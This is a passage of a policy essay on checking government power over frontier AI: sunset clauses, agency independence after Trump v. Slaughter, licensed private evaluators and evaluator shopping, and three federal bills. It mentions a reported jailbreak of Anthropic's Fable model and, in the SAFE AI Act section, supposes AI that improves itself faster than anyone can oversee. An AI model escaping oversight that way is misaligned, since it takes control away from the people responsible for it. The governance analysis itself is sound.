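The EU's AI Act requires yearly reviews of its lists of banned and high-risk uses. These reviews began to fall due in 2025, but skipping one would not end any power. The European Commission's power to change the act's compute threshold runs until August 2029, then renews automatically for another five years unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. This is nearly the opposite of a sunset clause, because critics have to win a vote to end the power.

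Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, which required businesses to tell customers in some situations that they were dealing with AI, was due to expire in May 2025. Legislators extended it to July 2027 and, in a separate bill, narrowed the disclosure duty. Because this was a modest consumer law, its renewal is weak evidence of what would happen to a power to stop the release of a frontier model. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would provide a stronger test. Its compulsory federal testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

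Both supply-chain laws that the Pentagon used against Anthropic originally had sunset clauses. Congress made the 2010 law permanent in 2018, and it moved the expiry of the 2018 law from 2023 to the end of 2033. It made both changes before anyone had used either law against an American AI developer, so legislators had no such case to consider.

### The case against expiry dates

An expiry date puts good laws at risk as much as bad ones. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, argues that the repeated threat of expiry lets members of Congress extract more from interest groups that want a law to continue, and makes planning harder for everyone. She recommends a presumption against sunsets, though a weaker one for emergencies and experiments. Fagan and Faure (2012), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars*, reply that her argument works well for taxes but she applies it too broadly.

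AI safety is arguably both an emergency and an experiment, and Gersen thinks temporary laws are especially suitable for newly recognized risks, because legislators learn more before they vote again. But the objection still matters, because a law with a 90 percent chance of surviving each renewal has only a 59 percent chance of surviving five. The developers it regulates will send lobbyists every time, while public interest may fade if no disaster has happened, even if the law prevented one. Lobbyists can also weaken the law without defeating it, by demanding a higher compute threshold as a condition of renewal. Reformers used the same leverage to end bulk phone collection in 2015.

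A legislature could limit this risk by putting an expiry date only on the power most open to misuse, such as blocking a model's release, and making the reporting duties permanent. The public would then still be informed about the models after a lapse, so a critic could more easily vote against renewal. But if a dangerous model appeared after the lapse, officials would know about it and have no proper power to stop it, which is roughly the position they were in when they turned to export law.

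## Independent bodies, outside evaluators and courts

Expiry dates limit how long officials hold a power. A legislature can also give the power to people the president can't easily control, or require officials to persuade such people before using it. The usual choices are independent agencies, private evaluators and judges.

### What makes a body independent

Independence has several parts, and a body can have some without the others. American lawyers mostly argue about one of these, tenure. A president can dismiss an official with "for-cause" protection only for neglect or misconduct, not for disagreeing with him.

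Tenure protection delays a president's control of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) but doesn't prevent it, because the president appoints new commissioners as terms expire. The FTC has five commissioners with staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) explains. With terms of that length, a president fills about three of the five seats in four years (5 × 4/7 = 2.9).

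Independence also depends on funding. The Federal Reserve pays its costs from its own income, while Congress votes on the budget of CAISI, the American AI testing body, and can punish it by cutting that budget. A body also needs its own experts, or it has to trust what developers and other agencies tell it. An agency that relies on the Justice Department to bring its lawsuits can't easily sue a company that the attorney general wants to protect.

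Partly independent agencies did poorly at resisting political pressure in the earlier cases. The FDA's scientists had expertise but little protection from political control, and the health secretary overruled them on Plan B. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has fixed terms and a limit on seats per party, but its statute never expressly protected commissioners from dismissal. Its staff ordered the early review of ABC's licenses the day after President Trump complained about Jimmy Kimmel.

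### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities". The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the restriction was unconstitutional.

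Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president and makes him responsible for seeing that officials carry out the laws. The president needs subordinates to do this, and Roberts reasoned that a president can't answer for those he can't remove. The first Congress took this view of department heads in 1789, and the Court applied it to a postmaster in 1926.

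*Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision, had let Congress protect FTC commissioners from being fired at will by the president because their work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FTC executes the law when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues for penalties. The Court overruled what was left of the 1935 decision.

Roberts also argued that insulating an agency from the president doesn't insulate it from politics, because Congress then gains influence over it. He quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who is now a justice and joined the dissent. He added that voters know whom to blame when a president controls the agencies. The objection is fair, since commissioners whom nobody can remove may misuse a power too. But elections are a weak check on the misuse of a safety power against one company, because few people choose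 a president based on how the government treats a single AI developer.

On the same day, the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently, refusing by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook* to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while her lawsuit continued. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the Court reasoned that the Federal Reserve follows in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses kept free of presidential control so that politicians could not manipulate money. The president also owed Cook an explanation of the evidence against her and a chance to respond. A new AI regulator would have no such predecessor, so this exception probably wouldn't protect it.

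After the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress could still create a commission to write binding AI rules, license models and impose fines, but it could not stop the president from dismissing members who resisted him. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, calls a commission with protected members one of the most popular proposals for governing AI. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing by an "independent oversight body", and AI executives repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress in 2023.

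*Slaughter* also affects laws that Congress passed before the ruling. The FTC enforces about 80 statutes, and Congress gave it many of them on the assumption that a president couldn't direct its commissioners. Justice Neil Gorsuch asked in a separate opinion whether Congress would have delegated so much power if it had foreseen the ruling. A legislator who voted for one of those statutes because an independent body would apply it has lost that safeguard, though the duties the statute imposes haven't changed.

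Roberts left some room for bodies with no executive power. He cited an older case that contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may only help Congress to legislate. A body that only tested AI models and published the results might therefore still have heads who are protected from dismissal. It could perhaps sit within the legislative branch, like the Government Accountability Office. Its heads would probably lose that protection if it could fine a developer for refusing access. The ruling concerns the federal president, so states can still protect their own regulators if their constitutions allow it.

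### European and British bodies

The European and British AI bodies never had the kind of independence that the FTC lost. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, and the commissioners can direct it. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, which helps if a French minister wants leniency for a French developer.

Britain's AI Security Institute, like CAISI, sits inside a government department, and neither body has a head who is protected from dismissal. The institute still published an embarrassing analysis in October 2026, months after American officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews. The difference seems to have come from the politicians in charge, so Britain's record is weak evidence of what the institute would publish if a minister objected.

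### The case for private evaluators

Because the president can now control almost any federal regulator, some writers want to move part of the work outside the government. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, points out that no president can fire the head of a private auditor "by letter on a Friday evening". Officials would influence evaluators mainly when granting or reviewing their licenses, rather than day to day. Outside evaluators might also have told the public how serious the jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable model was in June 2026, when people had to choose between believing the government, which had not disclosed its evidence, and believing the company's denial.

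Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" before the *Slaughter* ruling. Under their proposal, a government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them, and each AI company would have to hire one. Competition should reward regulators that find better and cheaper ways to meet the government's targets. Supporters used to argue mostly that agencies take years to write rules and can't match AI companies' salaries. Since *Slaughter*, they also have a political argument.

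Freedman makes this argument most confidently in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*. He wants accredited private testers, called independent verification organizations, to measure how dangerous a model is, and officials to decide what to do about it. He thinks commissioners protected from removal were never very independent, because defying a president could still damage their careers.

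Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model, and Clark's company would be one of the evaluators' customers. Their interests are a reason to look closely at how evaluators would earn their money. Wilf-Townsend is more cautious and warns that a badly designed private system could easily be worse than a well-designed agency.

### Fees, access and licenses

A developer that chooses its own evaluator will be tempted to pick the least demanding one, a practice called evaluator shopping. Wilf-Townsend cites a study of pollution audits in Gujarat, India, by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues. Auditors chosen and paid by the factories systematically underreported pollution. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and monitored them better, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell.

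This is good evidence against letting companies choose and pay their auditors, although it can't show which of the changes mattered most. The same changes may work less well for AI because there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is, whereas anyone checking a pollution auditor can measure the same chimney again.

Having few potential customers makes evaluators more dependent on each one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. An evaluator with two clients that pay equal fees would lose half its income if it upset one and lost the contract, while an accounting firm with 500 such clients would lose 0.2 percent. Evaluators also depend on developers for access. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an article in favor of licensed verifiers, notes that some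 of the best testers, such as METR and Apollo Research, "survive on whatever access they can negotiate".

In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic suggested several remedies. The government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and a common industry fund could pay them. Evaluators might also have to wait before taking a job with a developer they had examined.

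But Anthropic was circulating a weaker draft bill by October, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The draft let evaluators certify themselves, without a license or any government standard. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to sell the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. This system would be much like the one that failed in Gujarat.

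Most remedies for evaluator shopping give officials more control. Whoever licenses and assigns evaluators can send a lenient one to a friendly developer and a hostile one to a critic. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, a Commerce Department official appointed by the commerce secretary would license evaluators. If one of three licensed evaluators reported that a model the White House wanted to restrict was safe, the department could find problems with that evaluator's paperwork at the next review, and the other two would see the risk of reporting similar findings.

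Long licenses and a formal procedure for revoking them would help, as Wilf-Townsend suggests. A public lottery would be better than having an official assign the evaluator, because neither the developer nor the government could choose who it is.

A harder problem is that officials can ignore the evaluators. One reader of Freedman's article pointed out that the Commerce Department had acted in June on a single reported jailbreak and would not have waited for outside testers to agree. The reader asked what would make an administration honor a measurement it dislikes. An evaluator's report can make a bad decision embarrassing, but the decision will stand unless a law requires officials to wait for the report or lets a court enforce it.

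Others want the government to do the testing, at least at first. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with so few laboratories, government testers could be faster and more independent than private ones. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, also favors starting with government testing, because a private market doesn't yet exist. It would let the government gradually hand the work over to private firms it had approved. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders for mandatory independent audits and safety standards set by the government. Government testing protects the public better than private testing does against a developer that wants an easy evaluator, but less well against a president who wants a particular result.

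From 2028, a new Illinois law will require the largest frontier developers to have an outside audit every year, the first such requirement in any state. A president can't cancel a state law by dismissing an official, though Congress could override it. Evidence on outside auditors may come sooner from Washington. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. Nobody yet knows whether either kind of audit will restrain officials, or even developers.

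### Anthropic's safeguards and the June order

Anthropic's framework also includes four ways to stop an agency from misusing a power to block models. The Commerce Department's June 12 letter, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, is a useful test of each. However, the department sent it under an export law that the framework would not have changed.

**The agency would have to sue to fine a developer or block a model.** In June, officials would have had to show a judge the jailbreak, in a closed hearing if necessary, while the models stayed online. Anthropic could have answered with its claim that other public models gave the same help. Of the four safeguards, this one would have changed events the most. It would also be the most dangerous if the officials were right, because people could keep using a harmful model while the case was pending.

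Anthropic's October draft went further by requiring the judge to decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not mention the harm from leaving the model available. Listing only the harms of blocking favors the developer, though a judge might well consider the other harms anyway.

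**Action only on listed violations.** The agency could act only on four listed violations, such as a missing report or a finding of catastrophic risk by the developer or its evaluator. A jailbreak reported by a business partner is not on the list, so the department would have needed Anthropic or its evaluator to confirm the danger first. That requirement would probably have prevented the letter. It could also delay action on a real danger, because an evaluator may have finished its report before anyone discovered the jailbreak. Requiring a new test within, say, two days of a credible warning would shorten the delay.

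The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards. Under that rule, officials would have needed to try the same prompts on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could find the same flaws. Officials treated OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, more leniently than Fable. The Center for American Progress quotes OpenAI as saying that it began with a limited preview for trusted partners at the government's request. OpenAI reportedly had approval for a broad launch by July 8.

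In August, five Democratic senators wrote a letter complaining of "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). An equal-treatment rule needs a public standard, or nobody can tell whether officials have followed it. Even with a public standard, there are so few frontier models that an official can nearly always find some difference between two of them to justify unequal treatment.

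In an emergency, the agency could issue a provisional order before a court ruled, but the order would lapse after a set period unless a judge upheld it. How much this helps depends on how long that period is. The June restriction lasted 18 days, so a 14-day limit would have ended it four days sooner, and a 45-day limit would have made no difference.

### Three federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with four colleagues, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Under its emergency power, as described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final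 order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge the order in the federal courts in Washington.

Under this bill, officials act first and judges review the decision afterwards, which is the reverse of Anthropic's first safeguard. A provisional order followed by a final one could keep a model offline for 135 days without a renewal. A developer could hardly ignore the order while contesting it, because the penalty is up to $10 million per violation per day. The secretary could also rely on his own view of the risk, though the bill defines catastrophe through a closed list much like California's. The summary mentions no duty to treat comparable models alike.

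The bill has one protection that Anthropic's four safeguards lack. The emergency power would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Had that clause been law, Anthropic could have used it to challenge the June letter. But the department could have replied that it was acting on other grounds, such as foreign military intelligence, the subject of one of the export rules it cited. A safer clause would cover any restriction officials impose because of what a model can do, whatever reason they give.

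Trahan has since revised the bill. Its rivals are now the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3 (Targeted News Service), and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Hashim and colleagues compare the three proposals. All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department. None would override stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have.

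| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Private verification organizations | Private verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Safety standards set by the government |
| How officials block a model | Emergency order lasting 45 or 90 days (July version) | Withholding approval | Blocking its release, or an emergency order |

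The MONITOR Act would make officials' delays more powerful. If a model needs approval, an official can hold it back by not acting on the application. That leaves no order to challenge or to expire, so time limits on orders would do little good. A deadline for decisions would work better, particularly if the model could go on sale when officials missed it, but that could also release a dangerous model because an agency was short of staff. A public standard for approval would at least let a developer compare its treatment with a competitor's.

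The SAFE AI Act would set such standards for everyone, which should make unequal treatment easier to prove. But the same department would write the standards, place the testers and block models. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. That power has a serious safety justification, because AI that improves itself could advance too fast for anyone to oversee, but an administration could also use it to hold back a company it disliked.

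The sponsors promise due process and say the emergency authority is for "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). But the secretary's power to halt models would take effect almost immediately, while most of the act would take 18 months to start. For much of that time, he might hold the bill's strongest power without the standards that would help a court judge whether he had used it fairly.

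### How quickly courts act and what they can reach

All these safeguards depend on courts in the end, and courts have varied a great deal in speed.

| Official act | Time before a court gave relief |
|---|---|
| Pentagon's designation of Anthropic | Less than a month, under one of the two laws |
| FCC's early review of ABC's licenses | Nearly seven months |
| Commerce Department's restriction on Fable and Mythos | None; the department withdrew it after 18 days |
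| Russia's blocking of Grani.ru | Six years |

ABC caused some of its own delay by waiting 112 days to sue. The judge stopped the review 99 days after ABC sued. That is quick for a lawsuit, but if a new model leads the market for six months, 99 days is more than half of its best period for sales. A developer in that position has a strong reason to negotiate, as Anthropic did in June, even if it expects to win. Judges can issue temporary orders within days, but they are often reluctant to when officials say national security is at stake.

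Courts also need something to review. There was no order for a judge to strike down when OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after a request, or when Kimmel's program went off the air in 2025. Plaintiffs also need standing, which the doctors who challenged the mifepristone rules lacked. And judges may agree with the government. The FRONTIER Act would send appeals to the D.C. Circuit, which upheld one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic.

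Courts are better than any evaluator at examining motive. Judge Rita Lin used the Pentagon's own memorandum and its shifting sworn statements to find that it had retaliated against Anthropic. An outside tester could have told her whether Claude was likely to fail during a military operation, but not why officials had started to worry about that.
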